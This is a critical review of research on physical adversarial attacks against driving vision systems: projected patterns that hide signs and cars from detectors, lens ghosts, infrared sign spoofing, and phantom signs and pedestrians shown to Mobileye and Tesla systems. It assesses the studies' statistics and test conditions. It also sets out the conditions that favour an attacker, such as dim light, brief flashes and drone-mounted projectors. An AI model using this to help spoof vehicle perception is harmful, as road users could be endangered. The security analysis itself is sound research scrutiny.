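The researchers placed a 3,000-lumen projector 1.5 to 2.5 metres from the model and moved a phone along a rail to film it from up to 20 degrees on either side. They counted the frames in which a detector failed to report a car with confidence above 0.6. The table gives the averages for an attack distance of 1.5 metres.

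| Ambient light | YOLOv3, no attack | YOLOv3, attack | Mask R-CNN, no attack | Mask R-CNN, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 0% | 59% | 26% | 46% |
| 200 lux | 0% | 31% | 30% | 36% |
| 500 lux | 0% | 23% | 25% | 18% |

The success rate of "up to 100%" in the paper's summary applies to YOLOv3 at 100 lux, with the camera within 7.5 degrees of straight on. Over the full range of angles, the average was 59%, partly because much of the pattern disappears from view on one side of the car.

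The paper also gives an average of about 96% for those central angles at 1.5 to 2 metres. If this covers all three light levels, it is hard to reconcile with the table. The central angles make up 15 of the 40 degrees, so a 96% rate there should give an overall average of at least 36%, even if the attack never worked at the other angles, but the table gives 31% at 200 lux and 23% at 500 lux. Perhaps the videos contained fewer frames from the central angles.

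Mask R-CNN missed the model car in about a quarter of frames with no projection at all, so the figures in the "attack" column include errors that the projector didn't cause. The pattern raised the miss rate by 20 percentage points at 100 lux and by 6 at 200. At 500 lux, Mask R-CNN missed the car less often with the pattern than without it.

The car was harder to hide than the stop sign, and brightness alone doesn't explain the difference. The projector's specifications imply roughly 1,300 to 1,900 lux at two metres, about three times the brightest ambient level in the test. YOLOv3 missed the car in 23% of frames, but it missed the flat stop sign in 96.5% at a similar ratio of 2.7. The pattern covered only part of the car, and the rest kept its normal appearance.

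According to the paper, distances of 1.5 to 2.5 metres from a one-tenth-scale car simulate 15 to 25 metres on the road. This scaling is reasonable for the car's apparent size but not for the projector's light. A full-size car has a hundred times the surface area, so lighting it equally brightly from ten times the distance with the same lens would take a hundred times the output, or 300,000 lumens.

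### Patterns learned on the object itself

Biton and colleagues, whose program learns each pattern on the real target, used small objects close to the camera. In their main comparison, at 100 lux, they repeated each test ten times and averaged the confidence scores.

Against YOLOv3, the projected patterns reduced the average score to 0.04 for a 33-centimetre model car and to zero for a small stop sign, a potted plant and a cup. With printed patches, all four objects still scored 0.96 or higher. Against Faster R-CNN, using a different attack method, the projected patterns reduced the cup's score to zero and the car's to 0.12, but the plant's only to 0.46 and the stop sign's by only 15%.

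The scores are not reliable to two decimal places. An early version of the paper by Biton and colleagues gave YOLOv3 scores of 0.16, 0.26 and 0.15 for the car, plant and cup, while the published version gives 0.04, 0 and 0. The learning procedure may also make the attack look more effective than it is. It stops as soon as the score in a photograph drops below a target, so in a noisy scene a score that is low by chance can end the search. Scoring many new photographs of the finished pattern would be a fairer test than using the last one taken during learning.

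Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the detector's confidence threshold. For the potted plant, the projected patterns lowered three detectors' confidence scores to 0.46, 0.38 and 0.34. All three would miss the plant at a threshold of 0.5, but none would at 0.3.

To find out which conditions mattered, Biton and colleagues attacked the model car once under each of the 81 combinations of three projectors, three light levels, three camera distances and three angles. For each run, they recorded how far YOLOv3's confidence fell, as a percentage of its score without the projection.

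| Condition | Median fall in confidence at each setting | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Projector output | 1,800 lumens: 6.7%; 3,000: 9.2%; 6,000: 29.6% | 0.09 |
| Ambient light | 100 lux: 12.7%; 200: 10.6%; 400: 8.9% | 0.33 |
| Camera distance | 0.5 m: 0.7%; 1 m: 15.9%; 1.5 m: 76.5% | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Camera angle | straight on: 45.5%; 20° to one side: 10.5%; 20° to the other: 6.3% | 0.11 |

The p-value is the probability of finding differences at least this large if the condition had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and only distance meets that standard here.

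The medians are low, even though the attack almost completely hid the same car from detection in the main comparison. That comparison used the strongest projector, the dimmest light, the longest distance and a camera facing the car directly. Changing those settings removed most of the attack's effect. Surface colour also mattered, although the cup tests behind that finding used only three runs per colour.

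**Why distance seemed to help.** The attack seemed to improve as the camera moved away, even though the pattern then covered fewer pixels. But the model car also covered fewer pixels, and Biton and colleagues report that beyond 1.5 metres YOLOv3 didn't detect it at all, with or without a projection. The longest distance in the test was therefore also the longest at which YOLOv3 could detect the car without a projection.

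At half a metre, the image showed the toy car large and in detail around a patch only 4.5 centimetres wide, and the projected pattern made almost no difference. At 1.5 metres, the image contained less detail to outweigh the disturbance. The attack may have worked better at the longer distance largely because the detector already had difficulty recognising a small, distant toy.

There is some evidence against this explanation. The researchers chose 1.5 metres for the main comparison because the detector still scored the clean car close to 1.0 there. A printed patch at that distance didn't lower the score, so the detector could tolerate some disturbance. But a printed patch doesn't add light to the scene, as a projector does. Projecting plain light or random colours at each distance would show how much of the drop in score came from the learned pattern and how much from projector glare on a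 small object.

In either case, the result doesn't mean that attacks on real cars get stronger with range. A detector can recognise a full-size car from far beyond 1.5 metres, and the distance at which it becomes less reliable depends on how large the car appears in the image.

**Transfer.** Biton and colleagues also tried their patterns on other detectors. They report average falls in confidence of 35.6% for patterns made for YOLOv3 and 52.4% for patterns made for Faster R-CNN. These averages include the detectors the patterns were made for, and without them the figures are about 22% and 49%.

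The results varied widely between objects. The YOLOv3 pattern on the stop sign stopped YOLOv3 from detecting it and lowered the score of YOLOv11, a much newer member of the same family, by 31%. It had no effect on the three other detectors. For the plant and the cup, the same method cut YOLOv11's score to zero. YOLOv11 couldn't detect the model car even without a pattern, so it may have had trouble with some of these small objects from the start.

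### The disagreement over ambient light

Lovisotto and colleagues found that the attack fails in a brighter room. Biton and colleagues found no significant effect of ambient light, and the early version of their paper concluded that the patterns are robust to varying lighting conditions. The disagreement matters outside the laboratory, where ambient light varies far more than in either experiment, because an attacker would not need to wait for dusk if the patterns were robust.

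The two studies conflict partly because they tested different light levels. Biton and colleagues' 81 runs went no higher than 400 lux. For YOLOv3, the detector both studies tested, Lovisotto and colleagues also saw little change up to 300 lux, where success was still 96.5%. In their tests, success collapsed at 440 and 600 lux.

The ratio of projected to ambient light may have differed too. Biton and colleagues give their projectors' total output but not the lux that reached the patch. The patch covered only about 20 square centimetres, so a projector at close range could have lit it many times more brightly than 400-lux room lighting would. In that case, all three of their ambient light levels would count as dim by comparison.

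The two teams also measured different things. If a pattern lowers a detector's score from 0.95 to 0.35 in a dim room, to 0.39 in a brighter one and to 0.43 in a brighter one still, the fall in confidence shrinks gradually, from 63% to 59% to 55%. But with a detection threshold of 0.4, the detector misses the object in the first two rooms and finds it in the third. If all the frames in each room are alike, the attack's success rate drops from 100% to zero between the second room and the third. A count of missed frames can therefore change abruptly when the pattern's effect weakens only gradually, and an average fall in confidence can hide an abrupt change that matters.

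The 81 runs were also poorly suited to detecting an effect of light. Distance changed the outcome so much that it could easily have hidden a smaller effect. At half a metre, the distance used in a third of the runs, the median fall in confidence was below 1%, which left almost no effect for brighter light to reduce. With only one run per combination, the researchers also couldn't separate the influence of light from ordinary variation between learning sessions.

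A p-value of 0.33 means that differences at least this large would turn up about a third of the time if light had no effect. It doesn't show that light has no effect, because the test might have missed a substantial one. Showing robustness would require evidence that any effect is small, such as a narrow range of plausible values around zero. The medians fell at each step, from 12.7% to 10.6% to 8.9%, a loss of nearly a third in the direction the optics predicts.

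The p-value for projector strength, 0.09, also misses the usual standard for significance, yet Biton and colleagues conclude that the brightest projector is the most effective. They are probably right, but a brighter projector helps mainly because it raises the ratio of projected to ambient light. A darker room raises the same ratio, so it should help the attack too. The early version of the paper lists lighting conditions among the factors that affect performance, which contradicts its own claim of robustness.

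Biton and colleagues learned new patterns at each light level, but this does not explain why their results differed from those of Lovisotto and colleagues, who also computed new patterns each time. Those patterns still failed in brighter light.

*Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* reports model-car results for nearly the same range of light as the 81 runs, and it counts missed frames. YOLOv3's miss rate fell from 59% at 100 lux to 31% at 200 and 23% at 500. Together with the stop-sign data and the physics of mixing light, these results make a strong case that ambient light weakens projected patterns. The light level at which an attack fails will depend on the projector, the surface and the network, so no laboratory figure can serve as a universal limit.

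### Light aimed at the lens

Man and colleagues sent their pictures into the camera as lens ghosts instead of projecting them onto a surface. They used a camera made for automated driving and a classifier that sorts pictures into eight kinds of American traffic sign. The classifier was right 96% of the time on ordinary pictures.

An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the wrong label the researchers had chosen. In the simplest version, the attacker knew the camera but not the classifier, and projected an ordinary picture of the desired sign. The appearing attacks used a dark background, while the hiding attacks laid the ghost over a printed sign.

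| Distance from projector to camera | Size of the projected picture | Appearing attack | Hiding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 32 × 32 points | 41% | 33% |
| 2 metres | 16 × 16 | 36% | 33% |
| 3 metres | 8 × 8 | 34% | 34% |
| 4 metres | 4 × 4 | 15% | 10% |
| 5 metres | 2 × 2 | 10% | 0% |

The picture becomes coarser with distance because the lens is small and the projector's beam spreads. At twice the distance, the lens catches a quarter as many of the projector's points. At that rate it would still catch about 8 × 8 points at four metres, but the sizes in the table shrink faster, so the long-distance results may understate how well the attack works.

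The appearing-attack rates at four and five metres are about what chance would produce. A classifier with eight labels that always output the same label, whatever was projected, would match the label the researchers chose one time in eight, or 12.5%.

An attacker who also knew the classifier did much better. Man and colleagues computed patterns to suit the few points available at each distance and allowed for the camera's colours and exposure. The appearing attack then worked every time at one metre and only slightly less often at greater distances. Hiding attacks did worse, especially from three metres.

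The appearing attack was much less successful with a different camera and no new colour measurements. It succeeded 75% of the time at one metre, 46% at two, 34% at three and 12.5% at four. The last figure is again exactly the rate expected from chance. The second camera had a simpler lens that captured less detail, and the researchers couldn't switch on its automatic exposure, so the drop may have had more than one cause.

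In a hiding attack, the ghost must cover the sign almost completely. A ghost adds light to the picture but doesn't erase what is underneath, so the classifier receives the real sign and the ghost together. Any uncovered part of the sign keeps its normal shape and colours, which favour the correct label. Even when Man and colleagues combined the sign and an 8 × 8 pattern by computer, which avoids the alignment problem, they got the chosen wrong label in only 75% of attempts. In the laboratory, imperfect alignment made the attack less successful.

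Automatic exposure helps by dimming the real sign. In the researchers' model,

brightness of the real scene = normal brightness × ambient light ÷ (ambient light + projector light),

with both kinds of light measured at the camera. They estimate that full success needs projector light equal to about four-thirds of the ambient light. The camera would then record the real scene at three-sevenths of its normal brightness, or 43%. The sign is fainter but still visible, so the ghost still has to cover it.

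Keeping it covered is difficult if anything moves. A ghost's position depends on where the projector appears in the camera's view. Man and colleagues found that

ghost position = centre − (light position − centre) ÷ r,

where *centre* is the middle of the picture and *r* is a fixed number for each ghost. If *r* is 2, a light that shifts 60 pixels to the left moves the ghost 30 pixels to the right. As a car approaches, the sign moves across the picture in its own way, and the two separate unless the attacker keeps correcting the aim. Without accurate tracking, Man and colleagues say, an attacker could inject ghosts only now and then.

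These tests also skipped object detection. The researchers cropped each picture to the ghost area and gave it to the classifier, but in a vehicle, an object detector would first have to draw a box that included the ghost. They acknowledge assuming that it would and show one example in which YOLOv3 detected a projected stop sign, but the success rates are for the classifier alone.

### Old networks and one newer test

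Most of these results concern networks from the 2010s: Faster R-CNN (2015), Mask R-CNN (2017) and YOLOv3 (2018). Researchers keep using them because their internals are public and because they can compare their results with earlier attacks. YOLOv11, from 2024, is the newest detector in the projector experiments described here, but Biton and colleagues tested it only with patterns made for older detectors.

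Mask R-CNN is older than YOLOv3 but resisted the stop-sign patterns better, so a newer network isn't necessarily safer. As the retrained sign classifiers showed, success rates are specific to each trained network, and they can't be applied to a current detector without testing it.

Some recent studies still use older detectors for their physical tests. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used an image-generating network to design camouflage that blends a vehicle into its surroundings. They tested it on the newer detectors YOLOv8 and ViTDet using only digital images, and their projector experiment targeted the older Faster R-CNN.

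In that experiment, the researchers used a projector instead of paint to put road and aerial scenes on 3D-printed models about 18 centimetres long. They did this in near-darkness, with the phone camera close to the projector. All 15 camouflaged samples counted as successes.

The results depend heavily on the confidence threshold. Fang and colleagues counted a detection only if its confidence was above 0.948 in the aerial scenes and 0.806 in the others, because those values gave the best balance of correct and false detections on ordinary pictures. In one group of samples, the camouflaged vehicles scored as high as about 0.7, so some of them could have counted as detected under the model-car study's threshold of 0.6. The fifteen samples, filmed in the dark from one position, show that the camouflage can remain effective after being projected and rephotographed. They provide almost no evidence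 about a projector attack on a road, which the test was not meant to assess.

### From cause to frequency

Indoor experiments can show that a projected pattern causes a detector to miss an object, because the object, camera and room lighting stay the same while the pattern is turned on and off. The evidence is strongest where the detector rarely misses the object without a projection and patterns made for other networks have little effect, as with YOLOv3 and the stop sign at 440 lux. It is weak for Mask R-CNN and the model car, where misses were nearly as common without the attack as with it.

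The chance of success on real roads is a different quantity. In principle, it is

the sum, over all conditions, of (how often the condition occurs) × (success rate in that condition).

Indoor experiments can estimate an attack's success rate under the conditions researchers choose, often because the attack has a reasonable chance of working in them. They can't measure how often an attacker would find a suitable sign at 120 lux, with a clear line of sight and a car whose network responds to the pattern.

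For this reason, even an average over many laboratory conditions can mislead. The attack's five success rates against YOLOv3 on the stop sign average 73%. If Lovisotto and colleagues had also tested five daylight levels and the attack had failed at all of them, the average would have dropped to 36%, even with the same projector, sign and network.

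## Outdoor and moving-vehicle trials

Outdoors, natural light changes by the minute, the background is a real street, and the camera may be moving towards the target. Few teams have tested projections under any of these conditions. Lovisotto and colleagues drove a car towards their stop sign, Biton and colleagues attacked a parked car and a stop sign on university grounds, and Nguyen and colleagues projected false lane lines in front of a small robot car. Nassi and colleagues also tried phantoms on commercial Mobileye and Tesla systems, but outsiders can observe only how these systems respond.

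All three teams caused the errors they intended, but their trials kept many of the advantages of a laboratory. Two of the teams also left out details needed to judge how widely the results apply.

### A drive towards a projected stop sign

Lovisotto and colleagues ran their outdoor trial on a private road at their institution in early October. The sign stood two metres high with the projector about two metres in front of it, the same distance as in the lecture theatre. Shortly before sunset, the ambient light on the sign was about 120 lux. A car with its headlights on approached at 10 to 15 km/h while a phone inside it filmed the sign. The results cover the approach from 18 metres to about 7 metres, where the sign left the frame.

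The researchers ran the video through the same four networks as before. The two sign classifiers missed the stop sign in every frame, and the two object detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, missed it in over 77% of frames. Indoors, at the same light level, the detectors had missed it in 100% and 97% of frames. Lovisotto and colleagues write that the outdoor results closely match the indoor ones, which is accurate for the classifiers but overstated for the detectors.

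The remaining frames could be enough for the car to register the sign. At 10 to 15 km/h, the car covers those 11 metres in 2.6 to 4 seconds. If a detector found the sign in 22% of the frames and those frames were consecutive, it would detect the sign for 0.6 to 0.9 seconds, several times longer than a typical tracker takes to register an object. If those frames were isolated from one another, the tracker might never register the sign.

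The researchers reused the patterns they had computed indoors for 120 lux, without taking new colour measurements on the road. The patterns still worked, even though daylight has a different colour from ceiling lamps and the background was different. This is good evidence that a pattern can still work after a change of scene if the amount of light stays about the same. But the sign, the projector and the distance between them had not changed, so the trial doesn't show how well a pattern would work on a sign that the attacker had never measured.

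The team filmed at 450, 280, 190 and 120 lux on one clear evening. The success rates above come from the darkest level, 120 lux. The paper plots results for the other three levels but gives no overall success rates for them. Those rates would be more useful for judging a real road, because YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN both recovered somewhere between 180 and 440 lux indoors.

The light was also oddly low for the time of day. The sample frames at 120 lux date from about 5:40 pm, and sunset that day was at 6:23 pm. A clear sky usually gives around 400 lux at sunset and more before it, so the sign was probably in shade or facing away from the brightest part of the sky. This helps the attacker, because a shaded sign can be dim enough well before dusk. It also makes the time of day a poor guide to the light on a particular sign.

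The phone recorded 240 frames per second, so each exposure lasted at most 1/240 of a second, during which the car moved less than two centimetres. A camera recording at 30 frames per second, a common video rate, may keep its shutter open for up to 1/30 of a second in dim light. At 15 km/h, the car would travel about 14 centimetres in that time. The trial therefore provides little evidence about motion blur in such a camera.

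A person drove the car and the researchers ran the networks on the recording, so the trial did not test how driving software would react to the projection. For the sign classifiers, they again marked the sign in the recording by hand. The trial also has no data from the last seven metres of the approach, and Mask R-CNN had been hardest to fool at short range indoors.

### Patterns learned outdoors

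Biton and colleagues set up a projector, a camera and a computer outside. Their university chose the times and places so that the trials would not affect pedestrians or traffic. As in the laboratory, the program learned each pattern on the spot, but this time it attacked YOLOv4, a successor to YOLOv3.

The detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0 for the parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for the stop sign. The car result adds to the indoor tests, which used a 33-centimetre model car, by showing that a projection can hide a full-size vehicle from a detector at least once.

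Each result is a single score from the end of a noisy learning process, not a success rate for the finished pattern. At a threshold of 0.4, the stop sign's score of 0.39 would count as a miss, but only by 0.01, and the next photograph might have scored higher.

They also don't report the outdoor light level, the time of day, the distances or the number of runs. Distance had by far the largest effect in their indoor experiments, and given the physics, ambient light is the most likely obstacle outdoors. Without these figures, nobody can tell how difficult the conditions were for the attack.

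Biton and colleagues rule out moving and hollow targets, and say that a printed patch has the advantage in both cases.

The program learned its patterns through a camera set up at the site, and the trial included no drive past the target, so it does not show whether the attack works against a moving camera. The researchers also acknowledge that their projected patches are conspicuous and could make observers suspicious.

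### False lane lines in front of a robot car

In the trial by Nguyen and colleagues, a small robot car steered itself using its camera, so false lane lines projected onto the track could change where it went.

Each of the ten runs lasted 13 seconds. The robot drove normally for five seconds at 1 to 2 metres per second, about walking pace. The projector then switched on at the place the robot had reached and stayed on for the remaining eight seconds.

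They measured *steering deviation*, which for each frame is

| steering command − average command in an undisturbed run |.

The average deviation was 0.274 with the projection, about 15 times the 0.018 measured in undisturbed runs. A simple digital attack that altered the camera's pictures inside the robot's software produced almost the same deviation, 0.272. Replacing the steering commands directly produced 0.723.

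The size of the effect is less certain than the paper suggests. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.226 to 0.322 for the projection. With ten runs and the reported standard deviation of 0.125, the usual formula gives a wider one:

0.274 ± 2.26 × 0.125 ÷ √10, or about 0.18 to 0.36.

Even the lower end is ten times the undisturbed value, so the projection almost certainly coincided with a real change in steering.

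The robot's resulting movement is much less clear. Nguyen and colleagues reported the deviation in the software's own steering units without converting it into degrees, and they did not measure the robot's actual path. It may have left its lane, or swerved and recovered. At its stated speed, the robot would cover 8 to 16 metres in eight seconds, so the false lines may have been in view for only part of that time. In that case, the average understates the largest swerve.

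It is also slightly uncertain whether the robot followed the false lines or reacted to an unfamiliar bright area. The researchers list sham attacks among their controls but give no separate results for them. A run with a plain patch of light on the track would help distinguish the two explanations. The second is plausible because the network had learned to steer from pictures of the team's own track.

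This trial falls between a laboratory test and a road test. Unlike the other two trials, it used both a real projection and a vehicle that steered itself. But the researchers kept the artificial lighting constant to within 5%, and the robot lacked the later checks of a full driving system. Below 50 lux the robot drove worse even without an attack. Its steering became unstable above 3 metres per second, or 11 km/h, so the trial can't show what false lane lines would do to a car at 50 km/h.

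### Conditions and counts

The table lists the conditions that could have helped the attacker in each trial, followed by the amount of evidence.

| | Lovisotto and colleagues | Biton and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | About 120 lux, shortly before sunset | Not stated | Constant artificial light, level not stated |
| Vehicle speed | 10–15 km/h | No moving vehicle | About 4–7 km/h |
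| Camera to target | 18 m down to 7 m | Not stated | Not stated |
| Target | Fixed sign | Fixed sign and parked car | Fixed stretch of track |
| Advance work | Colours measured indoors on the same sign | Pattern learned on the target itself | Projector placed to match the robot's timing |
| Attacked network | Known | Known | Known, but the false lines did not rely on this |
| Vehicles | One car, carrying the camera | One parked car, as a target | Two robot models, with results from one |
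| Sites | One private road | University grounds, number of sites not stated | Test track, number of sites not stated |
| Runs | Not stated | Not stated | Ten |

Lovisotto and colleagues must have made at least sixteen passes, because each of the four networks had its own pattern and each pattern was tested at four light levels. But the figures for any one network at 120 lux might come from a single pass.

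The number of passes matters more than the number of frames. Frames from one approach share the same light, the same aim of the projector and the same path of the car, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that an attack succeeds on every one of *n* independent approaches. The lowest true success rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

0.05^(1/n).

If a projector attack succeeds every time a vehicle approaches, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 5% after one approach, 74% after ten and 95% after 59. To support a claim of 99% success per approach, a team would need about 300 approaches without a failure, and the claim would still cover only the site, light level and neural network tested.

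In later work on infrared attacks, success rates varied widely between repeated drives with the same set-up. Kühr and colleagues placed a rotating infrared display on a speed-limit sign in an indoor car park and drove towards it five times, at up to 10 km/h. One network, ResNet-50, misread the sign in 29%, 54%, 64%, 48% and 28% of frames, so a trial with only one drive could have reported a rate as low as 28% or as high as 64%. The average is 45%, but with only five drives the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 64%.

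**Speed.** None of the three projector trials compared results at different speeds, so it is unclear whether their low speeds made the attacks more likely to succeed. At 50 km/h, a car goes from 18 metres to 7 metres away from a sign in 0.8 seconds, so a hiding attack has to fool the detector in far fewer frames than at 10 km/h. But faster movement also blurs the picture, and the sign has to be hidden from further away because a faster car needs more room to stop.

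### Infrared light as an alternative

Because people can see projector light, some researchers looked for other kinds of light. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, call projector light "far from being stealthy" and the equipment bulky. People can't see near-infrared light, but many camera sensors record it, usually as red, purple or magenta, unless a filter blocks it.

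According to Zimmer and colleagues, an earlier attack, *Invisible Reflections* (Sato and colleagues, 2024), uses lasers to put large, invisible spots on traffic signs. They say the spots can cause a wrong reading but can't reliably produce a particular one. Their own method projects a pattern of infrared light without a laser and can aim for a chosen wrong label.

They tested it on a wider range of drives than any of the projector studies did. In a car park, with about 1,000 lux on the sign, they tried ten patterns for each of five goals. They filmed first with a stationary camera, then from a car approaching from 30 metres away.

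| Intended error | Still camera, share of patterns | 10 km/h, share of frames | 30 km/h, share of frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong label | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The still-camera column gives percentages of patterns and the two driving columns give percentages of frames, so a drop from 100% to 79.8% doesn't mean that movement weakened the attack by that much. The driving columns can be compared with each other. Tripling the speed made little difference in most rows, and in the last row the success rate went up. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to small changes in the car's path and to testing over several hours. Speeds up to 30 km/h evidently didn't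 seriously hinder a coarse infrared pattern. The same may be true of a visible projection, but none of these studies tested that.

**Ambient light.** Daylight also weakens attacks that use infrared light. Zimmer and colleagues estimated the effect by simulating the infrared light on photographs of German signs. Attempts to make a classifier read a lower speed limit succeeded 96% of the time at 10 lux, 92% at 2,000 lux, 81% at 3,000 lux and 41% at 4,000 lux.

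The paper's physical attacks went no higher than about 1,100 lux, which the paper describes as bright but is typical of a dull overcast day and far dimmer than a sunny one. This is still an improvement on the visible stop-sign pattern, which failed against most networks by 600 lux.

Kühr and colleagues ran into a different limit, the camera's exposure time. Their rotating display draws its picture a little at a time, so the shutter must stay open long enough to capture all of it. In bright daylight the exposure is too short, and they report that they could not test in those conditions. They restrict the attack to dawn and night.

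Darkness didn't always help the attacks. One two-part pattern made ConvNeXt, a newer classifier, misread a stop sign 15 metres away in 97% of frames in the brighter indoor test, but in only 0.2% at night. The researchers attribute the failure at night to a mismatch between the camera's exposure and the display's rotation. Most of their other night results were as high as the daytime ones or higher.

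Zimmer and colleagues found that headlights had no significant effect at 4 to 9 metres. They cite a United Nations regulation that limits the light from dipped headlights to about 22 lux on a sign two metres high at nine metres. This limit also helps to explain why headlights made little difference in the stop-sign drive. Adding 22 lux to the ambient 120 lux would lower the ratio of projected to ambient light from 6.7 to 5.6, which is still higher than in the second-darkest indoor test.

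**Distance.** The infrared display often failed at close range but worked from further away. With a full circle of light over a 30 km/h sign, ResNet-50 misread the sign in 3% of frames at 5 metres, 77% at 10 metres, 100% at 15 metres and 56% at 20 metres. YOLO11, a recent object detector, found a stop sign in every frame at 5 metres, but missed it in 44% of frames at 10 metres and in all of them at 15 and 20 metres. Faster R-CNN, a much older detector, found the stop sign at all four distances.

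If an attack works only at long range, the driver-assistance system reads the sign late, and the car may not have enough room to brake. A success rate averaged over the whole approach doesn't show this delay, because an attack that hides the sign until the last few metres can have the same average as one that works intermittently all the way.

Infrared attacks also work only on cameras that let infrared light through, whereas a visible projection can affect any colour camera. When Kühr and colleagues put an infrared-blocking filter on the same type of camera, two classifiers went from misclassifying every picture to classifying every picture correctly. Zimmer and colleagues argue that many modern vehicles lack such a filter because it costs money and makes the camera less useful in the dark.

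The infrared trials also kept the light source close to the sign. Zimmer and colleagues placed theirs two metres away, the same distance Lovisotto and colleagues had used for their projector, and Kühr and colleagues mounted theirs directly in front of the sign. None of these drives tested the longer ranges that Lovisotto and colleagues calculated for stronger projectors.

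## Tests on commercial driver-assistance systems

In tests on commercial driver-assistance systems, researchers can observe only what appears on the display and what the car does. These observations are less detailed than a frame-level success rate but more relevant to real roads, because a false sign that reaches the display has already passed every check in the software.

A group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel ran the best-known projector tests on commercial driver-assistance systems, using the Mobileye 630 PRO and the Tesla Model X. The group projected images, called phantoms, of signs, people and lane lines.

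### False speed limits on a Mobileye display

The Mobileye 630 PRO is an add-on device. Its camera faces the road through the windscreen, and a small display shows the driver warnings and speed limits. It can't steer or brake, so a successful attack shows the driver a wrong speed limit, but the driver still decides how fast to go.

In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) fitted the device to a Renault and drove at about 25 km/h towards a white screen. A projector 2.5 metres from the screen displayed a speed-limit sign on it. They counted a drive as a success if the device recognised the sign.

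To test the effect of ambient light, the researchers made 20 drives for every hour of the day. If this covers all 24 hours, they made 480 drives, far more than were reported for the other projector trials with moving vehicles. They graphed the success rates and concluded that the attack can work at any hour but works best in the evening and at night.

Twenty drives are enough to reveal a large difference between noon and midnight, but not to measure the recognition rate at either time precisely. If the device recognised the sign in 10 of 20 drives, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 27% to 73%. The researchers sorted the drives by hour but gave no lux readings, so the results can't be compared directly with the indoor experiments.

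The successful daytime attacks had three advantages over the projected patterns that mostly failed by 600 lux. A white screen has no colours of its own for the projector to overcome, the device only had to make out a circle and some digits, and a small picture concentrates the projector's light.

The same group later wrote that sunlight would drown out a phantom projected during the day. A patent application that draws on the group's work, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), puts daytime ambient light at 1,000 to 2,000 lux, which is typical of an overcast day. The daytime result is therefore reasonable evidence that a phantom can work in dull or shaded daylight, but not that it can work in direct sun.

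The researchers changed the sign's colours, shape and numbers to find out which of these the device checked. It accepted every colour scheme they tried, including black and white, so a phantom sign doesn't need accurate colours, as an adversarial pattern does.

Shape mattered much more. The device ignored speed limits on a triangle, a rectangle, a pentagon, a hexagon, a star, an arrow and an irregular polygon. *MobilBye* concludes that the device relies on shape alone, but this probably depends on the country. Speed-limit signs in the United States are rectangular, so a device set up for American roads would have to accept rectangles, which this one rejected.

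The researchers then projected 21 unusual speed limits. The device ignored 15 of them and displayed a number for the other six:

| Projected speed limit | Displayed speed limit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 69 | 60 |
| 71 | 70 |
| 88 | 80 |
| 180 | 110 |
| 190 | 110 |

The paper's claim that the system does not ignore incorrect signs is too strong, because the system ignored most of them. But in the last five rows, it did match an impossible sign to a known one. It apparently chose the best match without separately checking whether the sign was genuine.

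The device recognised the projected sign from about 5 to 16 metres away, depending on the sign's size. At 25 km/h, the car would cover those distances in 0.7 to 2.3 seconds.

Showing the picture for 100 milliseconds was enough to fool the device. Shorter times failed, which the researchers attribute to the camera's frame rate. At 30 frames per second, 100 milliseconds is three frames, half the number that the common tracker setting requires for a new object. The false number may also stay on the display after the picture has gone, since commercial sign readers commonly store the signs they detect.

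Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2021) also tried the attack on a city street with a 30 km/h limit, as they describe in *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector*. A drone carrying a projector cast a 90 km/h sign onto a building beside the passing car, and the Mobileye 630 displayed 90 km/h.

This demonstration did without the white screen and the tripod, two of the artificial features of the main tests. It shows that a drone attack can work, but a single demonstration can't provide a success rate, and neither paper gives the light level or the number of attempts.

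All of these projections were signs. The device also warns of pedestrians, but only in daylight, according to *MobilBye*. A projected pedestrian would be easiest to see at night, when the warning is unavailable.

A later study, *bAdvertisement* (2022), used a printed advertisement instead of a projector. The researchers hid a traffic sign in an advertisement of the kind found on the side or back of a bus, and the same model of Mobileye device read it as a real sign. Daylight doesn't wash out a printed sign as it does a projected one, but an attacker can't switch the printed sign off.

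### Phantoms in front of a Tesla

The Tesla Model X is a more serious test because its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, can brake and steer. Nassi and colleagues tested cars with two generations of Tesla's onboard computer, hardware 2.5 and hardware 3. The table lists the main tests.

| Phantom | Conditions | Speed | Trials | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Projected onto a closed road | 29 km/h | One drive described | Slowed to 23 km/h |
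| Lane lines | Projected onto a road | Not given in press reports | Not given in press reports | Steered towards the oncoming lane |
| Stop sign shown for 0.04 to 1 second | Projected onto a white screen 2 metres from the car | Stationary | 300 appearances | Recognised every sign shown for longer than 0.42 seconds |
| Stop sign in an advertisement | Television on a campus road | Not stated | One drive described | Stopped in the road |

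The researchers set the cruise control to 18 mph (29 km/h) and drove towards a picture of a person on the road. The car slowed to 14 mph, and the dashboard showed an obstacle. Only one drive is described, but the car is unlikely to have slowed by coincidence, because the dashboard showed that it had detected something.

Some accounts exaggerate the car's response. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* (2020), a Wired article republished by Ben-Gurion University, says the Tesla stopped for a phantom pedestrian, but the researchers' own description of the drive mentions only a 6 km/h drop in speed. The car was moving slowly, so a following driver should have had little trouble reacting. The test doesn't show how hard the car would have braked at 100 km/h.

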